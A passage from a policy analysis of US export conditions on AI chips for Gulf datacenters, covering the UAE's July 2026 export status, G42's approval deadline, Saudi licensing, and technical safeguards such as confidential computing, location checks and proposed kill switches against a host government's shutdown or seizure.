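A licence for a fixed number of chips works a little like building in stages, the remedy in Thomas and Worrall's model. The buyer gets one batch and has to behave well to get the next. Officials may not have had custody in mind, but each company could hold only a modest number of chips before it had to ask for more. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) treats the approvals as a precedent for later deals, though for G42 the precedent lasted less than eight months.

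Washington also considered making investment a general condition. Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change* describes draft rules that officials floated in March 2026. The rules would have given a simplified process to orders of up to 1,000 GB300s and required a licence for larger ones. Foreign buyers of more than 200,000 would have had to commit to investing in American infrastructure. At Humain's figure, 200,000 chips need about 620 megawatts, so this condition would have affected only very large sites. The investment condition was not among the main changes in the Commerce Department's November chip rule.

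### The Microsoft–G42 agreement

Microsoft and G42 had written their own conditions in April 2024, when Microsoft bought its stake in the Emirati company. Despite its name, their Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement is a contract between the two companies, though they consulted the US and Emirati governments about it.

According to Microsoft, its agreement with G42 holds both companies to American standards or better on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, technology transfer, data protection and responsible AI. They must also check who their customers are. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Reuters in 2024 that Microsoft could take G42 to arbitration in London if G42 broke the agreement.

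These terms would make it harder for G42's staff to copy a model quietly or rent machines to a Chinese front company. They would offer less protection against a government order. G42 can promise to guard a server hall against intruders, but not against the Abu Dhabi police. If Sheikh Tahnoun, who controls G42, supported the order, Microsoft might win damages from G42, but only after the delays of arbitration.

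The deal also increased what Microsoft has at stake. The company said it would have spent more than $4.6 billion on datacenters and equipment in the UAE by the end of 2025, and that it plans to spend another $5.5 billion or more by the end of 2029. Unlike OpenAI at Stargate UAE, Microsoft is paying for these sites itself, so it is the American company with the most obvious property to lose. It uses the chips to serve Emirati organisations and consumers, among others, so a shutdown would also be awkward for the Emirati government.

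### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a category in its export rules that mostly contains close allies such as Germany and Japan. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, the rule published in the Federal Register, does not treat the UAE exactly like Germany, because it still requires a licence for advanced AI chips unless the final recipient and every end user are on an approved list. The rule sets no limit on how many chips those on the list can receive.

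| Approved recipient in the UAE | Does the approval expire? |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies | No date set |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No date set |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | 6 April 2027 |

Anthropic, whose chief executive raised the possibility of expropriation, is not on the list. Other companies can ask to join, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The department also intends to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX.

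The rule does not repeat the security and reporting conditions of the November 2025 licences, though the May 2025 framework may still impose some. It keeps the restrictions on certain users and uses. Covington explains that an approved company still needs a licence if the chips are for a company with a Chinese parent, or to train a Chinese company's model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

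In *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) thought it unclear what the United States got in return. The rule's preamble mentions Emirati help in the war with Iran and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, a figure that probably includes pledges. But the rule doesn't make any approval depend on further investment or on keeping a datacenter running.

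Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary inaccurate and argued that the change would strengthen AI security, according to Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*. Core42 is one of the two Emirati companies that benefited most. A trusted company with a large legal supply of chips does have less reason to smuggle them, but that doesn't reduce the host government's power over the site.

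### G42's deadline

G42 and Core42 lose their approval automatically on 6 April 2027 unless the department gives notice of an extension. They can keep it by becoming "U.S. companies" by that date or by applying for a new approval. If officials keep to their 30-day limit, an application in early March would be early enough. The rule doesn't specify what would make G42 a U.S. company, whether a new headquarters, a new place of incorporation or majority ownership.

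Bloomberg reported preliminary talks about selling a majority of G42 to American companies. With four months left at the start of December, a new approval looks easier to arrange than a sale of that size. The approval would also leave Sheikh Tahnoun in control.

If G42 were an American company, it would answer to American regulators and courts, and its owners could appoint the people who run the machines. This would help prevent chip diversion, but it could make the custody problem slightly worse because the losses from a shutdown would fall on different people.

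Suppose half of the host's $0.2 billion monthly loss in the shutdown example is G42's lost rent. If Americans owned all of G42, they would bear that $0.1 billion loss instead. The host would then lose $0.1 billion a month and the American side $1.1 billion, raising the value of the threat from $0.4 billion to $0.5 billion a month. A partial sale would have a smaller effect. G42 now pays for part of any damage its own government does to the campus, which is one of the American tenants' better protections.

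Missing the deadline wouldn't stop Oracle and OpenAI from importing chips for Stargate UAE, or Emirati ministries from importing them for their own use. The deadline therefore puts much more pressure on G42 than on the UAE as a host.

### The Saudi terms

Exports of advanced chips to Saudi Arabia still require a licence. Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) includes the country among those subject to the requirement, and the November 2026 rule keeps it for Saudi Arabia's country group, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI can now receive chips in Abu Dhabi without a licence, but it would need one for the 500-megawatt Saudi site it has announced with Humain.

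Humain's known allowance is 35,000 chips. The United States approved it in November 2025, on the same day as G42's and during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington, according to Business Recorder's *US authorizes export of advanced American semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE* (2025). Humain's October 2026 plan with Nvidia involves about 27,000 chips, equal to 77 percent of that allowance. At the same power per chip, Humain's target of 1.9 gigawatts would take more than 600,000 chips, so the company would have to seek US approval many more times.

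The Saudi investment promises are also looser. The crown prince raised the kingdom's general pledge to almost $1 trillion during the visit, and DataVolt had already announced plans to invest $20 billion in American datacenters and energy. Neither promise rises automatically with the amount of compute in Saudi Arabia, whereas the Emirati promise is supposed to rise with the amount in the UAE.

For now, the United States has more control over the chip supply to Saudi Arabia than to Abu Dhabi, and less at stake in Saudi Arabia. An official who suspected that Riyadh might misuse its custody could leave the next application unanswered. To hold back chips from Abu Dhabi, the same official would have to persuade the commerce secretary to change a published list.

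### What each condition does against a host's threat

A condition can weaken a host's threat to shut down or seize a datacenter by keeping the American stake small, by making either act more damaging to the host, or by putting Americans in charge of the machines. The table sorts the main conditions by these effects, which are inferred because no host has tested them.

| Condition | Status in December 2026 | Effect on a host's threat | Main purpose |
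|---|---|---|---|
| At most 7 percent of a company's compute in one country | Withdrawn, never enforced | Limits the stake | Keeping frontier training at home |
| Fixed chip quantities | Apply to Humain; lifted for approved UAE buyers | Limits the stake | Checking buyers before they get more |
| Matching Emirati investment | Promised; progress unclear | Raises the host's cost | Bringing money to the United States |
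| Power to withdraw a country's favourable status | In force | Raises the host's cost | Punishing diversion and evasion |
| American operators | Announced for the Abu Dhabi campus | Changes who is in charge | Preventing diversion |
| Microsoft–G42 agreement | In force since 2024 | Changes who is in charge, but not against a state order | Preventing diversion and theft |
| Audits and reporting | Required in the 2025 licences | Little, beyond an accurate count of the chips | Preventing diversion |
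| G42 becoming American | Open until April 2027 | Changes who is in charge, but lowers the host's cost | Control over chip buyers |

The conditions against diversion are designed for an opponent who wants to avoid notice. An auditor's quarterly chip count can expose a company that has secretly sold some of the chips, but it reveals nothing new when a government openly shuts a datacenter down.

Some of these conditions would also help if a datacenter were seized, though that is not their purpose. American staff posted to watch for Chinese customers also know the passwords. Customer checks would make a seized site harder to rent out, because the new operator would need customers willing to deal with it. An accurate count of the chips would help a lawyer value a later claim.

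The newest rule also helps indirectly. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, introduced a licence requirement for chips in datacenters that provide a significant volume of compute to Chinese-headquartered companies (*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). The threshold is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100s, which is tiny compared with a Gulf campus. The requirement also applies if a datacenter changes its use after the chips arrive. A host that seized a site and rented it to a Chinese company would therefore break American export rules.

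Under the same rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face penalties including import restrictions, new chip licence requirements and a downgrade of their export status. Washington could presumably use similar penalties after a seizure unrelated to China, but it hasn't said that it would, which weakens their deterrent effect.

In November, the new rule removed one protection, the diffusion rule's export controls on the weights of some closed AI models. Export law is therefore no longer an obstacle to a developer that wants to put its best model in the Gulf. Developers can still decide which models to run there, and technical safeguards on the chips may limit what a host could do with them.

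The published conditions also don't require any Gulf government to keep the electricity on, or to give notice before cutting it, in return for chips. Such a requirement would be the most direct remedy for a shutdown. If the UAE had no intention of interfering, it would have given up little in May 2025 by promising 24 months' notice, as in Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg.

### Whether licence-free supply weakens Washington's hold

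The United States can still stop chip exports to the UAE. The law exempts export-control rules from the usual notice and comment period, and the July rule took effect four days before its official publication. An administration could probably remove the UAE from the favoured group just as quickly.

By easing its export rules, the United States has given up the automatic pause that licensing put on each purchase. When each purchase needed a licence, officials knew what a buyer wanted before it arrived, and they could slow deliveries during a quarrel without announcing anything. Now they have to act publicly against a partner. American chipmakers would object to losing the sales, and Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, noted the revenue that the easing created for them.

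The host may also have more chips in its custody by the time a dispute begins. G42's old licence covered 35,000 chips, while the new approval covers any number until April. Construction limits this for now, since the first 200 megawatts at the campus can power only about 64,000. But a company that fears losing its approval has a reason to buy early and store chips it can't yet power. If G42 expected its supply to end in April, the UAE would have its largest stock of chips when it had the fewest future deliveries to lose.

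On the other hand, reliable supply gives a host a reason to cooperate. In the seizure example, a 10 percent yearly chance of permanently losing the arrangement was enough to make seizing the machines, worth $13 billion, the better choice. If a standing approval cut that chance to 3 percent, cooperation would be worth about $15.7 billion and the host would not seize the machines. Case-by-case licensing lets Washington keep control of the supply, but each decision also reminds the host that the supply could end.

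The July rule also gave the UAE a new status that eases its access to military equipment, commercial satellites, and goods for oil production, desalination and nuclear power. If the UAE closed OpenAI's datacenter to win a concession, it would risk losing that access as well as the chips, and some of these goods would matter more to it than the rent from the datacenter.

The change probably weakens Washington's leverage over G42's next shipment but strengthens its leverage over the UAE as a whole, provided Emirati officials believe an American president would actually revoke the status. The rule gives them little guidance on this, because its only fixed penalty is G42's expiry date, which applies however well the UAE treats its tenants.

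## Can technical measures make a seized datacenter useless to the host?

If Abu Dhabi's government seized the first two buildings of the AI campus once they were full, it would have roughly 64,000 chips in about 900 racks, plus the network, the cooling plant and the generators. The disks would probably also hold encrypted copies of OpenAI's models. A developer can protect its models fairly well with products already on sale. The hardware is much harder to protect, because no AI chip on the market is known to stop working when a government seizes it.

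### Locking up the weights

A developer can encrypt its weights before sending them abroad and keep the key outside the host country. Cloud companies have offered encrypted storage for years. This encryption alone protects only the copies on disk, because a machine has to decrypt the weights to run the model.

Confidential computing also protects the weights while the model is running. The processors set aside a sealed area of memory that the machine's operator can't read, and decrypt the weights only there. The developer releases the key after remote attestation, a cryptographic check of what hardware and software a distant machine is running. If the San Francisco developer used this system in Ostria, each machine would start up as follows:

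1. The hardware measures the software it has just loaded and signs the result.
2. The machine sends this signed report to the developer's key service, which could be in Virginia.
3. The service checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer and that the developer has approved the software.
4. If both checks succeed, the service sends the key into the sealed area.
5. The machine decrypts the weights there and begins answering requests.

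According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), confidential computing protects the weights, the users' prompts and the model's answers in the chips' memory and on the links between chips.

If Ostria seized the site, the developer would set its key service to deny keys to every machine there. A person would have to decide this, because attestation identifies a machine and its software but can't detect that soldiers have taken over the building. Nvidia describes attestation as typically a one-time check at start-up, so denying new keys wouldn't stop a machine that was already running the model. The developer would also have to shut that machine down remotely. If Ostria had cut the power before the seizure, the machines would need new keys to load the model again, and the developer could withhold them.

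These products have improved quickly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (September 2025) found that only Microsoft's and Google's clouds offered confidential computing on Nvidia's H100 for production use. The H100 did not encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other chips. Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts both, but no cloud company yet offered it with that encryption. By August 2026, researchers were publishing speed tests of confidential computing on Blackwell chips. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* now lists Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, as well. VentureBeat describes the Rubin rack, announced in January 2026, as the first to extend the protection across all 72 of its chips. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI will use any of these protections in Abu Dhabi.

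It is also uncertain how well the protection would hold against a government that had the machines for months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which considers how countries could check each other's AI chips, finds "severe, unsolved hardware security challenges". But the protection doesn't have to be permanent, because if it took a government 18 months to read a model, the model would by then be well behind its successors.

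A developer that doesn't trust the lock can keep its newest models off foreign sites. It could run an older or smaller model in the Gulf and send the hardest requests to a datacenter in Texas. Customers whose data must stay in the UAE would get only the weaker model. The policy also rules out training the newest models there, because a site needs a model's weights to train it.

### Tamper detection and location checks

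Banks keep their most important cryptographic keys in small devices that erase the keys if somebody opens the case. AI chips have no comparable protection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes major, inherent difficulties in securing high-performance chips of any kind. Other proposals rely on cameras and seals to reveal tampering. These could help an inspector who visits twice a year, but if the host seized the datacenter openly, the inspector would already know about the seizure and couldn't get in.

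Location verification is closer to general use. In the ping-based method, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges this the most robust approach if inspectors follow up suspicious results. It calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and warns that the method's shortcomings have had too little attention.

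Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool lets customers monitor their chips and confirm where they are. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reports that it became generally available in May 2026 at no charge. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require neoclouds based outside the United States to use the tool. Neoclouds are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, and Core42 and Humain would probably count. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, about one and a half times what the first two Abu Dhabi buildings would hold.

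Location checks would do little about a seizure, because the chips would still be in Abu Dhabi, where they are supposed to be. The checks would become useful if the host then sent the chips to China.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering making location checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require them on advanced chips before export, according to Legis1, a site that follows legislation. A July 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee would accept several methods:

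- regular audits at the site;
- certification by an American company that it has continuous and secure control of the chips;
- ping-based checks;
- other methods that the commerce secretary approves.

The second method would suit Stargate UAE if OpenAI and Oracle operate it. They could certify the chips until a seizure, and would then have to stop certifying them. None of the three named methods would switch a chip off.

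The bill has support in both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote, while Legis1 gives the result as 42–0. In July, Senator Banks's office reproduced a news report, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), that the Senate's annual defence bill would include it along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. Those two acts also aim to restrict China's supply of chips and chipmaking equipment. In mid-November all three were still under consideration for the defence bill.

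In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the checks were feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's decision to require its own tool makes Foster's account more believable, though that tool is less demanding than an independent ping-based system.

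### Expiring licences and kill switches

To make seized chips useless, someone outside the host country would need a way to stop them. The most developed proposal is offline licensing. Each chip would leave the factory with a license to do a fixed amount of computing or to run for a fixed time. Unless the operator obtained a new license signed by a licensing authority before the old one ran out, the chip would stop or slow down sharply. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) traces the idea to the RAND Corporation, a research institute. RAND also considered a "fixed set", which would restrict a chip's network connections to prevent it from being added to a bigger cluster. That would limit training but leave inference mostly unaffected.

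An expiring licence would help most when seizure was most tempting. In the earlier example, a host that expected only three more payments, worth $5.4 billion, gained by seizing machines worth $13 billion. If the licences had 90 days left, the seized machines would yield only about $1.5 billion before they stopped working, so the host would do better to keep collecting the payments. If the licences had a full year left, the machines would yield $6 billion, and seizure would still be slightly more profitable. The licences would therefore have to be short, which means frequent renewals and more chances for one to go wrong.

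No AI chip is sold with such a licence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that a software update might add one to current chips, but that it is very unlikely to be secure against a state. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) predicts that versions built into the hardware will be more robust but take longer to develop.

Operators can already lock accounts and erase disks from abroad while they still have a connection. Some other industries can also lock the equipment itself. CNN reported in 2022 that Russian troops had taken farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a dealership in Melitopol, Ukraine, and moved some of it to Chechnya, where they found that it had been locked remotely. Although the lock disabled the machinery, it didn't prevent the theft, perhaps because the troops didn't know about it. A lock on AI chips would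 deter a government from seizing them only if the government knew about the lock and believed it would work.

Nvidia opposes building kill switches or backdoors into its chips. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, the company says its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It notes that hospital scanners and air-traffic radar also use its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* quotes the company calling such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". When Nvidia introduced its location software that December, it again said there was no kill switch, according to Mujtaba's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking*.

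The point about hospitals seems weak, because a rule could apply only to the chips in large datacenters. The security objection is better, because if every large datacenter needed renewals from one authority, a hack or an error there could stop much of the world's compute.

Most supporters of licensing have larger aims than protecting American property in the Gulf. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls for a "controllable pause button" that would let governments halt dangerous AI development even after the chips are in place. Others expect controls to allow more exports. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that countries could sell chips with restricted networking to buyers they would otherwise refuse. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, makes a similar case for location checks. Without them, it argues, officials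 must choose between broad restrictions that push buyers toward Chinese chips and generous approvals that allow smuggling.

| Measure | What it does after a seizure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting stored weights | Protects the copies on disk | In general use |
| Confidential computing with attestation | Protects the weights while the model runs, and lets the developer refuse to restart it | On sale |
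| Keeping the newest models elsewhere | Leaves the host with older weights at most | Any developer can do it |
| Chips that erase their keys when opened | Would protect the keys during a long physical examination | Proposed; on sale in small devices for banks |
| Location verification | Shows whether the chips have moved | Nvidia's tool in use; a legal requirement proposed |
| Expiring licences or remote disabling | Would stop the chips | Proposed |

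### What a switch would do to the host's trust

A switch that stops the chips after a seizure could also stop them during an unrelated dispute, such as one over oil prices. This matters in Abu Dhabi because G42 may own many of the chips there, and Emirati ministries are due to depend on some of them.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that G42's own chips earn the Emirati side $0.5 billion a month, and that switching them off would cost American suppliers $0.1 billion a month in fees. By the equal-split formula, Washington's threat to switch them off would be worth (0.5 − 0.1)/2, or $0.2 billion a month. Washington could make that threat even if the UAE had always treated its tenants well. At present, Washington can withhold future chips, but the UAE can keep using the ones it has already paid for.

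The same switch would let Washington retaliate against a shutdown. In the shutdown example without an embargo, disabling G42's chips in response would raise the host's monthly loss from $0.2 billion to $0.7 billion and the American side's from $1.0 billion to $1.1 billion. The host's threat would then be worth (1.1 − 0.7)/2, or $0.2 billion a month, down from $0.4 billion.

A host that understood this would ask for a lower price or something else in return. It might buy Chinese chips instead, if it could get enough. Suspicion alone can cause trouble for the seller. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 over possible tracking features in its H20 chips. Nvidia published its statement against kill switches in English and Chinese.

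Some designs would give the home country less power. The parties could put off switches only on chips that American companies own, although the host would gain more by seizing G42's chips. They could also require several parties to agree before anyone stopped a chip, so that Washington couldn't act alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a milder form of licensing that lets the outside party see what the chips are doing but not veto it. The UAE would find this easier to accept, but it wouldn't deter a seizure, because the chips would keep working.

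### How long seized chips would keep working

Without a switch, the machines would run until they broke or became too old to be worth running. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of a training run on 16,384 H100s. Meta traced about 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Faulty chips caused 148 of the interruptions, and faults in the chips' main memory caused another 72.

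If each of those 220 faults had permanently disabled a chip, Meta would have lost 1.3 percent of its chips in 54 days, or about 9 percent a year. This probably overstates the losses, since a restart clears some faults. But losses could be higher in Blackwell racks, which are denser than Meta's machines and depend on liquid cooling. They also put two chips on each circuit board, so a fault that local engineers couldn't repair might disable both, which would raise the yearly loss to about 17 percent.

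| Time since the seizure | Chips left at 9 percent a year | Chips left at 17 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 64,000 | 64,000 |
| 1 year | 58,000 | 53,000 |
| 3 years | 48,000 | 36,000 |
| 5 years | 40,000 | 25,000 |

On either assumption, more than half of the host's chips would still work after three years. The table leaves out other parts, and a single failed coolant pump can stop a whole rack. But pumps, power supplies and cables are easier to buy than Nvidia's chips, and Chinese companies make many of the optical parts that link racks. Engineers could also strip broken racks for spares, as Russian airlines did with the leased aircraft.

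Losing the vendors' help would hurt more gradually. The machines could keep running the firmware (the built-in software that controls the hardware) they had when seized, but they would get no security fixes, and Nvidia's engineers would no longer diagnose unusual faults. Khazna's staff should be able to maintain the buildings, though they would have less experience with the newest racks.

Training would suffer sooner than inference, where a failed machine usually interrupts only the requests it was handling. Meta's training run stopped unexpectedly about once every three hours. If faults rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 64,000 would stop about every 48 minutes. Meta's software handled nearly all the interruptions, only three of which needed significant manual work, and kept the chips productive more than 90 percent of the time. A host without comparable software and spare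 machines would waste much more of its compute.

Breakdowns alone would therefore be a poor deterrent. In the seizure example, a host that could count on lasting cooperation worth $20 billion would seize the machines unless their yield fell by more than about 22 percent a year. At 9 percent a year, the machines would be worth $33 billion to the host, and at 17 percent about $23.5 billion, both more than the cooperation is worth. Newer chips elsewhere would have to cause the rest of the decline by making the old ones less valuable.

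The chips would also be useful without OpenAI's weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and an Abu Dhabi research institute publishes the Falcon series. These models are generally weaker than the best closed ones, so the host would earn less. If it earned half as much, the first-year yield in the example would fall from $6 billion to $3 billion, and the machines would be worth $6.5 billion. That would be far too little to tempt a host that expected lasting cooperation, but a host that expected only three more payments would still gain slightly by seizing the machines.

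### Protection against a shutdown

Nvidia describes confidential computing as providing confidentiality and integrity, so nobody else can read the weights, or change the software without being detected. It doesn't prevent the host from cutting the power. Attestation could even lengthen an interruption slightly, because machines that restart must connect to the key service before they can load the model.

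Encryption and expiring licences could deter the host from seizing the site, but its threat to switch the site off would be just as strong unless Washington could retaliate.

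## Has hosting given Gulf states bargaining power so far, and would it last as AI advances?

Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia is on record as threatening to shut down, seize or interfere with a foreign datacenter. Since early 2025 both have obtained chips, weapons or easier trade from Washington while offering to host American compute. They were also offering money and military cooperation, so it is hard to tell how much the hosting offers helped.

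### What each side has given

The table lists what the two sides announced in the same period, but the timing doesn't prove that either side acted in return for what the other announced. It leaves out the withdrawal of the diffusion rule, which freed every country from the caps.

| Date | What the Gulf side obtained | What it gave or promised |
|---|---|---|
| March–May 2025 | Agreement on the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi; chip deals for Humain; a $142 billion Saudi arms package | $1.4 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States over ten years; matching investment in American datacenters; fewer Emirati AI ties with China; $600 billion of Saudi investment |
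| September 2025 | A licence for Microsoft to ship more chips to the UAE | Nothing new announced |
| November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300 chips each for G42 and Humain; for Saudi Arabia, the status of major non-NATO ally and a promise of F-35 fighter jets | Security and reporting conditions on the chips; a Saudi investment pledge of almost $1 trillion |
| July 2026 | For the UAE, licence-free chips for approved buyers and easier access to military equipment and satellites | Help in the war with Iran; a renewed promise of matching investment |

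Much of the middle column consists of things a country needs to host datacenters at all. The Abu Dhabi campus's two buildings would be empty without chips, so its American tenants wanted the chip approvals nearly as much as G42 did. Hosting doesn't require fighter jets, but the United States was selling weapons to Saudi Arabia long before anyone built AI datacenters there.

The order of events also suggests that custody had little to do with it. No part of the Abu Dhabi campus was running on any of these dates, so its tenants had almost nothing there to lose. Microsoft did have chips elsewhere in the UAE, which gave the government a little leverage. The government could have threatened Microsoft privately, and a private threat that worked would be the least likely to become public.

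The most detailed account of the lobbying doesn't mention one, though. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, describes Sheikh Tahnoun and other officials asking for chips for years. They approached the White House directly after the war with Iran began, asking for the UAE to be rewarded as an ally and citing India, which had gained better trade terms after becoming a major defence partner in 2016.

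### Why the UAE got its new status in July 2026

The Commerce Department explains the upgrade mostly in military terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) presents it as recognition of the UAE's defence partnership and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. This explanation fits the contents of the upgrade, though governments don't always give their real reasons. The department also lifted restrictions on support for Emirati drone programmes, which have nothing to do with datacenters. The timing fits too, because the UAE had been a Major Defense Partner since September 2024 without getting this treatment.

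Investment explains the timing of the easing less well, because the UAE had made its largest pledge 16 months earlier. In July it reaffirmed its promise of matching investment in American AI infrastructure, which probably made the easing simpler to defend.

Critics suspect that the Trump family's business interests played a part. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2026 that a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoun had agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the family's cryptocurrency firm, for $500 million, days before the 2025 inauguration. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democratic congresswoman, said the July decision "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme". The White House denied any conflict of interest. Consistent with the suspicion, the rule names two companies that Tahnoun controls, G42 and its subsidiary, as approved buyers. But their approvals are the only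 ones with an expiry date, and nobody has published evidence that the investment influenced the decision.

Hosting shaped the terms of the easing, though the department did not list it among its reasons. Eight American technology companies are on the approved list, and the rule in the Federal Register also lets them bring in thermal cameras and other security equipment for building datacenters. As Freifeld observed, the easing creates revenue for American firms, and a government that plans to host them can expect them to support it. This gives the host influence, but that influence comes from a shared interest and would disappear if the host began threatening the companies.

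Saudi Arabia had pledged about $1 trillion and planned gigawatts of datacenters, and a Saudi developer was building Trump-branded towers, but the country still needs a licence for every large order of advanced chips. Promises of hosting and investment were not enough by themselves to remove that requirement. Comparing the two countries can't isolate the cause, because Saudi construction is also less advanced than the UAE's and fewer American companies are waiting to use it. The war seems to best explain when the UAE got its new status, and hosting seems to best explain why American AI companies got so much out of it.

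### Trump's threat to tax datacenters abroad

On 20 November 2026 Trump told a White House press conference that he would not allow American companies to build datacenters in other countries. He then said they could build abroad, but would have to pay "a tremendous tax" for doing so. *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* (Stan, 2026) reports that he had not yet told his own officials. His one example was an unnamed company that wanted to build in Finland, where Google had announced a €13 billion investment in September.

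Trump didn't explain how his proposed tax on American companies building datacenters overseas would work. Bragg (2026), in *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*, points out that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and that Trump didn't say whether he would ask Congress for this one. None of the White House's releases that day set out a policy, and by early December nobody had reported a bill or an executive order to carry out the threat. The president could get part of the same effect without Congress by removing American companies from the list of approved chip buyers in the UAE that his Commerce Department had drawn up four months before.

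Trump's reason was that "China will take all of them". He may have meant that China would win the datacenter business, or that it would get control of the sites. Either way, the danger he described came from China, not the host.

A modest tax could change where companies build. In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a tax of roughly 2 percent of revenue would cancel the UAE's small advantage over an American site. If the American site faced an extra year's delay, the tax would have to be about 5 percent.

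Such a tax would immediately reduce the amount of foreign compute in the Gulf, so a host would have less to threaten. But it would also weaken the host's reason to behave well, because a host that expects fewer deliveries has less to lose by seizing what it already has. The unbuilt part of the Abu Dhabi campus is 24 times as large as the finished part. If American companies stopped after Stargate UAE's first gigawatt, the part still to come would be only four times as large, and once that was finished the host would expect no more deliveries.

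The tax could also make existing Gulf sites harder to replace. Bragg cites a count of 53 datacenter measures on American ballots through November 2026, and voters favoured limiting development in 52 of them. If voters block sites at home and the government taxes sites abroad, compute would become scarcer, and developers would pay more to keep the capacity they already have in Abu Dhabi.

Some of the planned datacenters might still be built, but under different owners. G42 is paying for Stargate UAE, and a tax on American companies that build abroad might not apply to an American company that rents from an Emirati one. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) describes the threat as a new policy risk to $153 billion of planned projects in the region, while Essaid (2026), in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, suggests that uncertainty about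 American policy could give the region's technology companies an edge. Both could be right, in which case the Gulf would have fewer datacenters and its governments would own more of what was inside them.

Trump's threat to tax American companies that build datacenters abroad also conflicts with the plan to turn G42 into an American company, since the tax would then apply to G42.

### The fear of seizure

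Amodei's January 2026 essay raised the possibility of expropriation, but he worried mainly that a host government would take over a very large site and put some of its AI to work for itself, rather than that it would demand concessions. He compared powerful AI to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with perhaps 50 million members who each think much faster than a person. He ranked this danger below the danger from China, because a country that only hosts datacenters can run a frontier model but can't build the next one. He thought that only very large sites posed much risk, and granted that building in such countries might help democracies compete with China, particularly if companies from democracies control the sites.

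His argument doesn't require the host to hold a large share of the world's compute. Suppose the whole Abu Dhabi campus held 5 percent of it, and all the world's compute ran Amodei's 50 million geniuses. The host would get 2.5 million of them. It could not overpower the owners of the other 47.5 million, but it could do a great deal of surveillance at home or hacking abroad. A host that wanted to do this would have no reason to give a warning, so bargaining theory is less useful here. The main protections would be the locks on the weights and the fact that any model the host did manage to run would slowly become outdated.

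Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a more urgent version of the argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought the clusters companies were then planning might train artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. If so, a Gulf dictatorship hosting them might seize them once the race to build AGI became intense, or somebody might steal the model weights and pass them to China. He wanted the clusters built in the United States or in close democratic allies.

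Aschenbrenner also noted that a host might never need to voice the threat. If OpenAI knows that Abu Dhabi can close an important site, it may avoid offending the Emirati government without being asked. Such deference would leave no record, so the lack of a recorded threat is weaker evidence against host leverage than it seems. It is still some evidence, because in late 2026 OpenAI has almost nothing to lose in Abu Dhabi, and it would be strange for the company to defer this much over a building that isn't yet in service.

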